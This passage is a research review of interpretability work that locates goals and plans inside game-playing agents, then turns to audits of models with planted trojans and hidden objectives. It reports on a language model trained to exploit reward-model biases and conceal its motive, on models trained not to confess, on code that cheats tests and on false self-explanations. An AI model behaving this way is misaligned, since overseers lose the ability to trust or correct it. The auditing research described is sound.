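Robotics researchers have started testing features while a policy acts. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes experiments on models that convert images and instructions into movements. The researchers silenced selected features, let the robot policy continue, and compared the change in its success rate with the change from silencing random features. They interpreted some of their results as a sign that the policy was broadly sensitive to interference, rather than as evidence that the selected features had the specific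 roles their labels suggested. A study of CoinRun would need the same comparison, because an agent that stops running to the right after an edit may have lost its goal or may no longer play well.

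## Goals and plans located inside other trained agents

Nobody has traced how the CoinRun agent chooses its actions, but researchers have partly explained how other agents choose theirs. In mazes, box-pushing puzzles and chess, they have found activations that correspond to where an agent is heading or what it will do several moves later, and they have changed the agent's behaviour by editing those activations. Whether these activations are the agent's goal depends on what they do.

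### A target, a plan and a standard for ranking outcomes

An analyst might find a representation of the agent's current target (the place or object it is heading for), a computation that plans a route to that target, or a standard for ranking the outcomes the agent could reach. Only the ranking standard is an internal objective in the full sense, because it would still govern the agent's choices after the current target was gone.

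Target representations, plans and ranking standards each need a different test. To confirm a target representation, the analyst changes it without changing the image, and the agent should travel to the new place. To confirm a plan, the analyst changes a later step, and the agent should change what it does now to carry out the altered plan. To confirm a ranking standard, the analyst changes it and offers the agent real alternatives in many different layouts. The agent should choose differently among them but still know where everything is and move as skilfully as before.

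Suppose that a maze agent goes to whichever destination has the higher score, where

score = value of the destination − 0.5 × number of steps to it

Suppose the cheese has a value of 5 and is 8 steps away, while the corner has a value of 3 and is 2 steps away.

| Edit | Score for cheese | Score for corner | Where the agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 − 4 = 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | The corner |
| Represented position of the cheese moved to 2 steps away | 5 − 1 = 4 | 2 | The false position |
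| Value of the cheese raised to 7 | 7 − 4 = 3 | 2 | The real cheese |

Both edits stop the agent from going to the corner, but moving the represented position leaves its preferences unchanged. That edit would also work on agents with different preferences, or with none. An agent might use the cheese only as a landmark for something that usually lies beside it, or it might walk towards whatever a certain channel marks without comparing destinations. So finding and editing a target does not show that the agent ranks destinations by some standard.

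### The channels that track the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* examines an agent that Langosco, Koch and colleagues had trained for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Its task was to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

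The researchers first tried to predict this choice from the maze's layout. They took about 5,000 mazes in which the path forks, with one branch leading to the cheese and the other to the corner. Using three distances, they predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps. That is odd if the agent is weighing the effort of getting there, since it cannot walk through walls. The researchers concluded that seeing the cheese nearby helps to trigger the agent to pursue it.

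They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. They inspected the channels by eye and found 11 whose positive activations followed the cheese. To test this, they replaced the activations in these channels with ones recorded in a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, a replacement from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, these replacements changed the most probable action at the fork in 11% of cases, compared with 40% for replacements from a maze with the cheese somewhere else. The channels therefore carry mostly the position of the cheese, along with a little other information.

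The most striking edit changed a single activation out of 32,768. The researchers set one point in channel 55 to +5.5, and the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It was harder to redirect to places far from its usual route to the top right. To measure this, they took the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on that the agent would take each step of the direct path to a square, and calculated

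(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

which is a typical probability per step. In 13 by 13 mazes with the cheese removed, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These figures sound higher than they are, because small doubts at each step accumulate. If every step of a ten-step path has a probability of 0.695, the agent follows the whole path without a wasted move only about 2.6% of the time. Putting real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than either edit did, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese, much as the CoinRun agent had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

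The researchers described themselves as working with the network's "internal motivational API", meaning a set of controls for what it pursues. Their results fit at least as well with the more modest claim that the channels record where the cheese is. In another experiment, they calculated the difference in activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to choose the cheese at the fork, and the agent often acted just as if it could not see the cheese. Adding the difference had no effect on cheese-seeking. If it had set how much the agent values cheese, adding it should have strengthened the attraction in at least some of the 100 mazes. A similar vector for the top-right corner had the opposite asymmetry, since adding it drew the agent towards the corner but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

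The network chooses between the cheese and the corner somewhere after these channels. A forum post about the same network, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer act as instructions to go up, right, down or left. Following these instructions leads to the cheese when it is in its usual region, but often to the top right when it is elsewhere. The post suggests that this failure may be traceable to particular channels, which would bring an analyst closer to the choice between destinations. But an instruction to go right is the result of that choice, and could come from either a comparison of two values or a habit.

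### Choosing the next of several keys

The maze contains only one object worth seeking. Heist, a game from the same collection, has up to three keys and a gem. The keys open locks, and the agent has to collect the blue, green and red keys in that order before it can reach the gem. Researchers later trained a network with five convolutional layers on this game to find out how it chooses its next target.

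They expected to find separate channels for separate objects, like the cheese channels. They recorded activations along one path through a T-shaped maze while swapping the object at its end. The same channels responded to all three keys and the gem, but at different strengths. A sparse autoencoder trained on these layers did not separate the objects either, which counts against the idea that each object had a dedicated feature hidden by superposition.

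In a cross-shaped maze without locks, the agent could have gone straight to any object, including the gem. It took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key 52% of the time. In both cases, it generally still navigated the maze successfully.

Large negative activations seem to explain this. They cover the parts of the maze the agent has yet to visit and fade as it collects each object. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of a level to −0.8 near the end. Adding a constant to the activations therefore makes the start of a level resemble a later stage, when the green key comes next. This does not explain why subtracting a constant favours the red key, and the researchers were unsure why it does. When they set the activations to zero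 over three arms of the cross, the agent went to the remaining arm every time. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to keep the agent out of an arm, whatever object was there, so the mechanism marks places rather than kinds of object.

On this account, the agent goes for the blue key because its activations are in the state that normally precedes collecting one, and it doesn't need to compare what the objects are worth. The key is useless in a maze without locks, so an agent that ranked outcomes by reward would go to the gem. The edit that redirected the agent changed something like its record of progress through the level. Most of the measurements come from one saved version of one network, and the constants pushed its activations well outside their normal pattern, so the edits may not work through the mechanism the network normally uses to select a target.

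### Plans in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them. A careless push can make a level unsolvable, so looking only one move ahead often fails. The agents in these studies use a recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next. The network has three layers and runs them three times before each move. Its training is model-free, so it receives rewards but no description of how the game responds to moves.

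Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that a model-free agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether and from which direction the agent would next enter it, and whether and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe used only the 32 activations at that square in one layer. The predictions formed routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. During the first moves of a level, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route. The decoded plans were more accurate when the agent stayed idle for the first five steps.

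To show that the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which a box could. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move to the start of the long one. They counted the edit as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edit with directions from untrained probes.

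| Layer edited | Agent takes long route | Control | Box takes long route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the controls, random disturbance alone often sent the agent the long way round, but the probes' directions did much better in every layer. This is good evidence that the agent uses the decoded plan.

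Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a similar plan in their own copy of the network, using harder standard levels. Their probe predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing the plan produced the intended move in 49.3% of cases on average. Some edits failed because the agent resisted moves that would trap the box. When the researchers counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked, the figure rose to 82.5%.

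They also trained a probe to predict which target square would receive a box next. It was much less accurate, and edits based on it worked in only 4.6% of cases, or 13.2% by the more generous count. The researchers could therefore read and change the agent's plan, but they found no comparably clear representation of its current target. The target may exist only as the place where the planned route ends. Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for a representation of each plan's value and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent did not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value.

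A year later, several of the same researchers moved from probes to individual channels and weights. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which most channels have a readable meaning. For example, a high activation at a square in a "box down" channel means that a box on that square will move down. The researchers identified 59 such path channels. Erasing the information these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels and 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

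Once the channels had meanings, the researchers could read the weights between them, as the Clarity team had done for curve detectors. The algorithm they found works roughly as follows:

1. Weights from the image start short segments of path next to the agent, the boxes and the targets.
2. Small grids of weights, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, lengthen the segments square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
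3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a segment and erase it, so that another route can take its place.
4. Where two routes for the same box compete, their channels inhibit each other until only the stronger is left.

The researchers tested this account by changing the network's weights. Removing the inhibitory weights between two directions left both routes active at once. Multiplying the plan extension kernels by 1.4 stabilized longer paths and helped the agent solve a 40 by 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 ones. The researchers found the same kernels and competition in four other networks trained from different seeds.

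Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, with an internal planning process and a learned value function, which they identify as the path activations. Targets make a route's activations more positive, obstacles make them more negative, and the agent chooses the route with the stronger activations. These values differ from the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every step, because they do not reflect a route's length. The agent still usually chooses short routes because they join up first.

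Suppose a path grows by one square at each end every time the network runs. A route of 6 squares joins up after 3 runs and a route of 10 after 5. If the longer route starts growing 3 runs earlier, it joins up first and the agent takes it, whereas an agent that subtracted a penalty for each step would still choose the shorter one. The researchers used this weakness to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The network contains no quantity that represents a dislike of long routes, although an observer who saw the agent only on ordinary levels could reasonably infer one.

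The evidence for a planning process is strong. Calling the path activations a value function is more debatable, since the same activations both store the plan and rank it, and the weights that start the path segments are what make targets count as good. The edits changed the agent's routes, or how far it could plan, but not what it was trying to do with the boxes. A more convincing test would alter those starting weights so that the agent pushed boxes just as skilfully onto another kind of square.

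### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a conventional search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues removed the search program to test whether the network looks ahead to future moves or relies entirely on rules of thumb about the present position. They studied the part of the network that proposes moves, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats the board's 64 squares as its tokens.

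The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. Each puzzle has one winning first move, followed by the opponent's reply and a third move, again by the player, that completes the idea. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that altered the strong network's choice but hardly affected the weaker one. They then ran the strong network on the original position and replaced the activations at one square with those from the altered position.

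Replacing the layer 10 activations at the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to about 13%. The largest effect among the 61 squares not directly involved averaged 0.55. One attention head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Cutting this connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and had a much larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

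These puzzles are not typical chess positions. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker in the rest. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that look-ahead varies greatly between positions. It can extend to seven moves, counting each player's turn separately, and the network seems to consider more than one line of play.

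Look-ahead does not always determine what the network plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations after each layer into a choice of move. In many puzzles, the activations from a middle layer gave the winning move but the final output did not. Almost half of these "forgotten" puzzles end in checkmate. The network usually replaced a sacrifice or another forcing move with a quiet one.

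The network still seemed to look ahead on the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on 8,648 of these puzzles, they found much the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. The network still represented the later moves of the winning line, and these representations still influenced the probability of the correct move. The training targets also favored the correct move. When the researchers ran the search that normally supplies the network's training examples, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on that move.

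An analyst who had found only the look-ahead circuit would have wrongly predicted that the network would play the winning move in all these positions. A network can contain a correct plan that causally affects its output and still produce a different action, because something else in the network outweighs the plan.

### Looking for the ranking standard directly

*High-level interpretability: detecting an AI's objectives* (Paul Colognese, 2023) proposes that researchers look for a network's objective directly instead of waiting for a full account of its circuits. It is hard to know what that objective would look like. An analyst can compare a target with a position on the board and check a plan against the agent's later moves. But a standard for ranking options shows only in the agent's choices, so she needs situations in which the options differ.

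In these agents, the value function isn't enough to predict what the policy does. The CoinRun agent ran past the point where its value estimate was highest. In 97.0% of the forgotten chess puzzles, Leela's value output was higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move the policy chose. In the Sokoban network, the value output probably just counts the squares in the planned paths.

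Sandmann and colleagues came closer to editing a ranking standard. They suspected that the final layers favoured cautious play, and measured this with

Δc = Σ π(m) · Δc(m)

Here π(m) is the probability of move m, and Δc(m) is how much the move changes a property c of the position, such as the safety of the player's king. The properties come from an older version of Stockfish, a chess program with hand-written evaluation rules. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, and later layers shifted towards protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

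They then added a vector to the activations that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. With the best setting, the network solved 519 more puzzles from a general set of 10,000 and failed 129 it had previously solved. On the separate set of forgotten puzzles, it recovered 71.7%. Random vectors helped much less. This resembles the test for a ranking standard, since one edit shifted the network's choices in a predictable direction across thousands of positions and left it playing well.

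However, the researchers had calculated the vector from its effect on the network's final choices, so it was likely to make play less cautious even if the network stores nothing like a weight on caution. They acknowledge that they cannot say how the network implements this preference, and they tested the edit on only one network. The result is useful because it shows that a preference can be adjusted from inside the network, but it does not show where the preference is located.

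Another approach is to infer the standard from behaviour. *IR$^3$* (2026) does this for language models by reconstructing a reward function that would explain how training changed a model's responses. It acknowledges the well-known problem that several reward functions can lead to the same policy. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the best action unchanged. That ambiguity is harmless, but in CoinRun it matters whether the agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level. Looking inside a network can resolve this only if the analyst finds the ranking standard.

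### Whether a goal is a distinct part of the network

Researchers disagree about whether trained agents usually contain a distinct goal that could be found. On one view, capable agents will store their goal separately from a general planner that applies it everywhere, because this is economical. Hubinger and colleagues gave a similar argument for expecting mesa-optimizers. If this view is right, a circuit analyst should find a compact component that is active in every situation, and replacing it should redirect all the agent's behaviour without making the agent less skilful.

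Shard theory, which maze study supervisor Alexander Turner helped develop, makes a different prediction. It holds that training builds many separate influences on an agent's decisions, each active in certain contexts. If so, an analyst should find several partial circuits that sometimes compete, and editing one should change behaviour mainly in the contexts where it is active.

The third view treats a goal as a description of behaviour. It owes much to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom attributing goals to a system is a way of predicting it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDermott and colleagues have turned this idea into a formal measure, based on how well a supposed utility function predicts what an agent does. On this view, nothing inside the network need correspond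 to the goal, and two agents with the same goal could have quite different mechanisms.

The maze study favours shard theory in some respects. It concluded that the agent has several context-dependent goals. But context-dependent behaviour alone is weak evidence, since the agent with the simple score at the start of this section also goes to the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, although its values never change. The 11 redundant channels are also weak evidence, because a network could store one goal in many copies. The effect of straight-line distance is stronger evidence, because it should influence an agent drawn to cheese by the sight of it, but not a planner with fixed values and a penalty per step.

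The chess results also suggest that look-ahead competes with caution. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still ahead just before the network's last block of neurons, so that block settles much of the conflict. Sokoban provides the best evidence for a general mechanism, as the same kernels build paths all over the board. These kernels form a distinct planner that can be found, but what it favours is spread over the weights that start paths, the weights that erase them and the speed at which paths grow.

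Arghal and colleagues found a similar pull in the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, which they instructed to reach a goal square on a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and opened the door every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had the key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. Probes could recover a rough map of the grid from the model's activations, including the position of the goal. The prompt had already stated that goal, so the probes confirmed a known target but could not show why the key attracted the model.

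The view that goals only describe behaviour doesn't involve any claim about circuits, so no finding about circuits can directly refute it. That view could still prove less useful than the alternatives. Someone who only watched the chess network play would probably conclude that it had missed the checkmates, but its middle layers had computed many of them. Discovering this led to an edit that recovered most of the lost solutions. However, someone relying on the look-ahead circuit alone would have predicted the wrong moves, so researchers also needed to check the internal analysis against the network's behaviour.

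Part of the disagreement may come from treating two questions as one. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) distinguishes the form of a goal representation from its meaning, a distinction borrowed from linguistics and logic. Form includes whether a goal is stored in one place or many, which an analyst might determine from the weights. To find out what a channel means, such as whether it represents cheese, any small yellow object or the end of the maze, she would have to vary those things separately.

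The choice of networks also affects what researchers have found. The maze and Sokoban networks keep their activations in the layout of the board, and Leela has a token for each square, so researchers have an obvious place to look for a target or a planned move. A ranking standard has no position on the board, so the ease of locating targets in these networks is little reason to expect that objectives will be easy to locate. No one knew these agents' ranking standards in advance either, so an analyst's findings can't be checked against a known answer unless researchers first plant an aim in a model.

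## Audits of models with planted flaws or hidden objectives

Researchers can check an auditing method against a known answer if they plant the flaw themselves. The Clarity team was doing this by 2019 with its auditing game. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* gives an example in which one researcher alters a network to classify any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher has to find the change without examining the images the network gets wrong, because examining them would turn the game into ordinary testing. The team wanted tools that would catch problems reliably rather than by chance, and Olah hoped that success against an opponent would carry over to real alignment problems.

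The dog-and-cat change would be hard to find because the network would behave normally on almost every photograph. Its dog and cat detectors could be unchanged, so the auditor would have to find the weights that combine them. The team does not seem to have published any results. In his later review in the comments on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Filan wrote that it would be good to learn how successful the auditors had been.

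### Planted triggers in image classifiers

Security researchers run similar contests, in which they plant a trigger, also known as a trojan or backdoor, that makes a model produce a particular wrong output whenever the trigger appears in the input. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) lists several of these contests, including a series of 27 tasks that the US standards institute NIST ran between 2020 and 2024. Most of them asked entrants to detect or repair tampered models, which a program can do without helping anyone understand the model.

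In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested understanding of a network by planting 12 triggers in an ImageNet classifier. They did this by altering a small share of its training images or labels. Four triggers were patches, such as a smiley face that made the network label an image "bullfrog". Four were styles, such as the texture of jaguar fur, which made the network label a photograph redrawn with it "vizsla", a breed of dog. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that made the network label an image "cicada". The patches and styles worked at least 82% of the time, and the objects worked between 31% and 43% of the time.

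Casper and colleagues then used nine tools to generate images that might reveal each trigger. They showed ten images per tool to members of the public, who chose the trigger from eight options. A thousand people took part, 100 for each tool and another 100 who saw the output of all nine. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and no single tool raised the average success rate above 50%. None of the tools helped people identify the style triggers.

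In a test directly relevant to the Clarity team's approach, Casper and colleagues produced feature visualizations of the ten neurons in the second-to-last layer that most increased the score of the trigger's target category. These helped less than visualizations of the category's own output neuron. The researchers suggest that the network recognizes a trigger through several neurons together, and that looking at individual neurons brings up many features unrelated to the trigger.

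They also tested 16 attribution methods on images containing a trigger patch. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector at locating the patch. Even a perfect score would have been of little use in an audit, because someone who already has images containing the trigger can see what the network does with them.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one entry in a follow-up competition beat the previous record of 49% on the 12 known triggers. Entrants also had to identify four secret triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

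| Entrants | Approach | Secret triggers identified |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | Searches for natural image patches that fool the network | 1 of 4 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Feature visualization of the target category | 3 of 4 |
| Moore and colleagues | Reconstructs a trigger, then describes and redraws it with other models | 3 of 4 |
| Nicolson | Ranks words by their effect on the category, compared with a clean network | 4 of 4 |
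| Yun and colleagues | Trains an image generator to fool the network, and compares it with a clean network | 4 of 4 |

Feature visualization worked well here after some adjustment. Tagade and Rumbelow found that simply maximizing the category's score tended to bring out the strong features the network had learned from ordinary photographs and hide the planted one. An auditor looking for an unwanted aim could face the same difficulty if the aim is a weak influence among many strong ones.

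Both entries that identified all four secret triggers used an unaltered network for comparison. Auditors of a naturally occurring flaw may not have this considerable advantage, though they might have an earlier version of the same model. The Clarity team was already working on "model diffing", a way to compare two networks in terms of their concepts.

The tests were also easier than the Clarity team's game because the auditors knew which category each trigger produced. Someone with only the altered network would first have to find the affected category among 1,000. A 2023 contest on language models also gave entrants the outputs and asked them to find the planted prompts. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), finding a prompt that produced the right output was much easier than finding the planted one, because the models also had unintended triggers. The game counts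 such triggers as wrong answers, but a developer would want to know about them.

### A language model trained to please flawed reward models

A trigger that makes a model label forks as cicadas is an association, not an aim. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted something closer to a goal. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores responses in place of a person. Reward models have biases, which a language model can learn to exploit. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit them wherever it could.

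Lindsey and colleagues (2025) summarize the training in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model first learned about the biases from documents, including accounts of a fictional Oxford study. Further training, partly by reinforcement learning, then taught it to act on some of them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes and urging people to vote when a conversation turned to politics. Training also penalized it for mentioning the biases, so it did not reveal its motive when asked.

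The researchers left some biases out of this further training. One was that reward models supposedly prefer poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The model never received a reward for writing such verses, but it wrote more of them as training on the other biases continued. It also became more likely to exploit new biases described in its prompt. Memorized habits would explain the chocolate but not the extra verses. Testing the model on biases left out of training therefore helps distinguish habits from a general objective, as moving the coin does in CoinRun. The results are good evidence that the model's behavioural objective is to please reward models in general.

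Four teams then audited the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and questioning designed to get around the model's secrecy. In one such questioning technique, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. The model had learned to conceal its motive when answering as the assistant, but it did not always do so when writing as the user.

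The result shows that outside access can be insufficient, but it is weaker evidence about the value of interpretability, because the teams with weights also had the data. The data described the biases in plain language, so a team with the right search term could have found them without examining any activations. Four teams are also too few to separate the effects of access and skill, and none could repeat the audit once they knew the answer.

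Automated auditors can play many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent, itself a language model, that could talk to the same target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, often failing because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Much of this gain could come from the number of attempts. If four independent agents each succeed 13% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is

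1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 43%

although something still has to recognize which of them is right.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and data searches were both key to winning. In one published example, the tools led an agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then asked for advice on a trip to Switzerland. The model suggested packing bottled water, which confirmed the suspicion. This is better evidence for interpretability than the human game provides, but it comes from one model, which the researchers had also used while developing the agent.

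### The planted objective in attribution graphs

The audits showed that people could find the objective, but they didn't show how the model used it. Lindsey and colleagues, who already knew the objective, studied this with attribution graphs, which trace how features contribute to a single output. They trained a transcoder with 10 million features on the kind of text used in the model's early training. This text included the documents about the biases but no conversations with an assistant.

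One feature represented the biases described in the fictional study. In ordinary text, it was active almost only where the text mentioned the study or those biases. Lindsey and colleagues then presented 100 short questions and statements as user messages to an assistant. The feature was active in all 100 cases, but when they removed the conversational format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem. Five related features were active in between 19% and 100% of the conversations and in at most 3% of the plain sentences.

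Lindsey and colleagues conclude that training had tied the biases to the assistant character. That would make the features easy to notice for an auditor looking for anything active in every conversation. But they would be poor predictors of any particular response, because they are active whether or not the model is about to exploit a bias.

To find out whether the features affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed them and measured three responses:

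| Response | Normally | With the features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a verse about the poem (not rewarded in training) | about 48% | about 12% |
| After a list of law schools, mentions the emergency number 911 (not rewarded) | 42% | 6% |
| After the same list, urges the user to vote (rewarded) | 56% | 0% |

The graphs suggest that the bias features combine with features for the context. In the poem example, they combine with features for poetry to activate others that add something to a finished text, and in the law example, they combine with features for law. A general tendency to please reward models would therefore produce behaviour suited to the specific context. This comes closer to meeting the test for a ranking standard than most of the edits to game-playing agents did, because one edit changed several unrelated behaviours, including two that training had never rewarded.

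In the chocolate example, the researchers asked the model for the best soup ingredient in one word, and it answered "chocolate". The bias features contributed to this answer, but features for things like herbs, which training had connected directly to chocolate, contributed more. Strongly suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". The model therefore had both a general aim and a habit that produced the same response. An analyst would need to find both to avoid missing the aim or overestimating how much of the behaviour depends on it.

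The suppression tests show that the bias features affect what the model does, rather than only representing the biases, at least in these three cases. This needed testing because the model had read documents about reward-model biases, so it would have had features for them even if it had never learned to exploit them. The tests do not show that the features hold the whole objective, since about a quarter of the extra verses remained. Lindsey and colleagues warn against treating the method as ready for safety audits.

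### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench is a broader comparison, covering 56 language models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations and by training on documents describing it. They also trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

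The auditor was again a language model. It investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools, then listed ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. Three tools that also use only the model's inputs and outputs did much better:

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Has the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
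| Has the model write many messages as the user | 53.2% |
| Supplies the first words of the model's answers to many questions | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Changes activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

In each of the first three, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts. Without this help, the same techniques did no better than chat. The agent often ignored the techniques or supplied opening words that the model would probably have used anyway.

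Sheshadri and colleagues tested five tools that read or change activations. On models trained on documents with the milder training against confession, the tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Without the honesty tool, the average for the other four was about 51%. The tools made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations, and they made the agent slightly worse wherever the researchers had used the stronger training against confession. The sparse autoencoder and the logit lens, which reads an intermediate layer as if it were the last one, gave little benefit on any type of model.

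A few successes don't show up in the averages. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation when specific legislation came up. In one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent identified it in 1 of 16 attempts with chat and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about policy. But two of the prompting tools succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on the same model. Another model praised only researchers from Anthropic. When made to write messages as the user, it invented users who said they worked there, which exposed the behaviour in almost every attempt. None of the internal tools helped with this model.

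Sheshadri and colleagues also found cases where the agent failed to use the internal evidence it had. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers expected by the tests. The autoencoder produced features for competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. A better auditor might have made the connection. The low scores therefore reflect both the tools and the agent using them, which was a fairly small model with a limited budget.

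The best tool's success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviours. Having the model continue plain text succeeded about 87% of the time on models trained on documents with the milder training against confession, presumably because those models reproduced text like the documents. On the hardest models, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. AuditBench is good evidence that conversation is hard to beat on models like these, but it doesn't show that conversation would be enough for a more secretive model. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier auditing game with models that deliberately underperform in tests, where access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough.

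### When the model gives a false explanation

Interpretability is unnecessary if a model will describe its own rule when asked. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test of what interpretability reveals beyond what questioning does. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no according to hidden rules, each based on one to four of ten facts in the prompt. In one scenario, the rule might be to violate a safety policy when oversight is low and logging is off. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some received no training in explaining it, and the rest learned to give a confident explanation based on entirely different facts.

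An auditor saw ten of a model's answers, along with the output of one tool, and had to predict its other answers. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool can improve these predictions:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information that the tool's output adds about a new answer, beyond what the ten examples, the model's explanation and the new prompt already provide. It is measured in nats, and an evenly balanced yes-or-no answer carries about 0.69 nats. A gain of 5 percentage points requires at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats. If the model's explanation already gives its full rule, I is zero and no tool can help.

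The experiments supported this. Asking for explanations worked at least as well as any internal method when the explanations were correct. When they were missing or false, gradient-based methods, which measure how the answer would change with small changes to each part of the input, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. An automated search through 78 further experiments found only small improvements on the gradient-based methods.

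Zhong and colleagues analysed why the other methods failed. Those methods' outputs mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt and what values those facts had, while the gradient scores reflected which facts affected the decision. A prompt that mentions oversight activates oversight features in every model, even one whose rule does not use oversight. Auditors therefore got a lot of accurate information that did not help them predict the model's answers.

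A weakness of the comparison is that the auditor received the tool's output for ten fixed prompts and could not test edits of its own. Lindsey and colleagues obtained their strongest evidence by testing edits.

### Auditors who know that something is there

In AuditBench, every model has a planted behaviour, so guessing does not hurt the agent's results. A developer auditing a new model does not know whether it has a hidden aim, and false alarms matter. Some internal tools seem likely to raise them. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often produced false confessions of faults, and the agent wasted effort investigating them.

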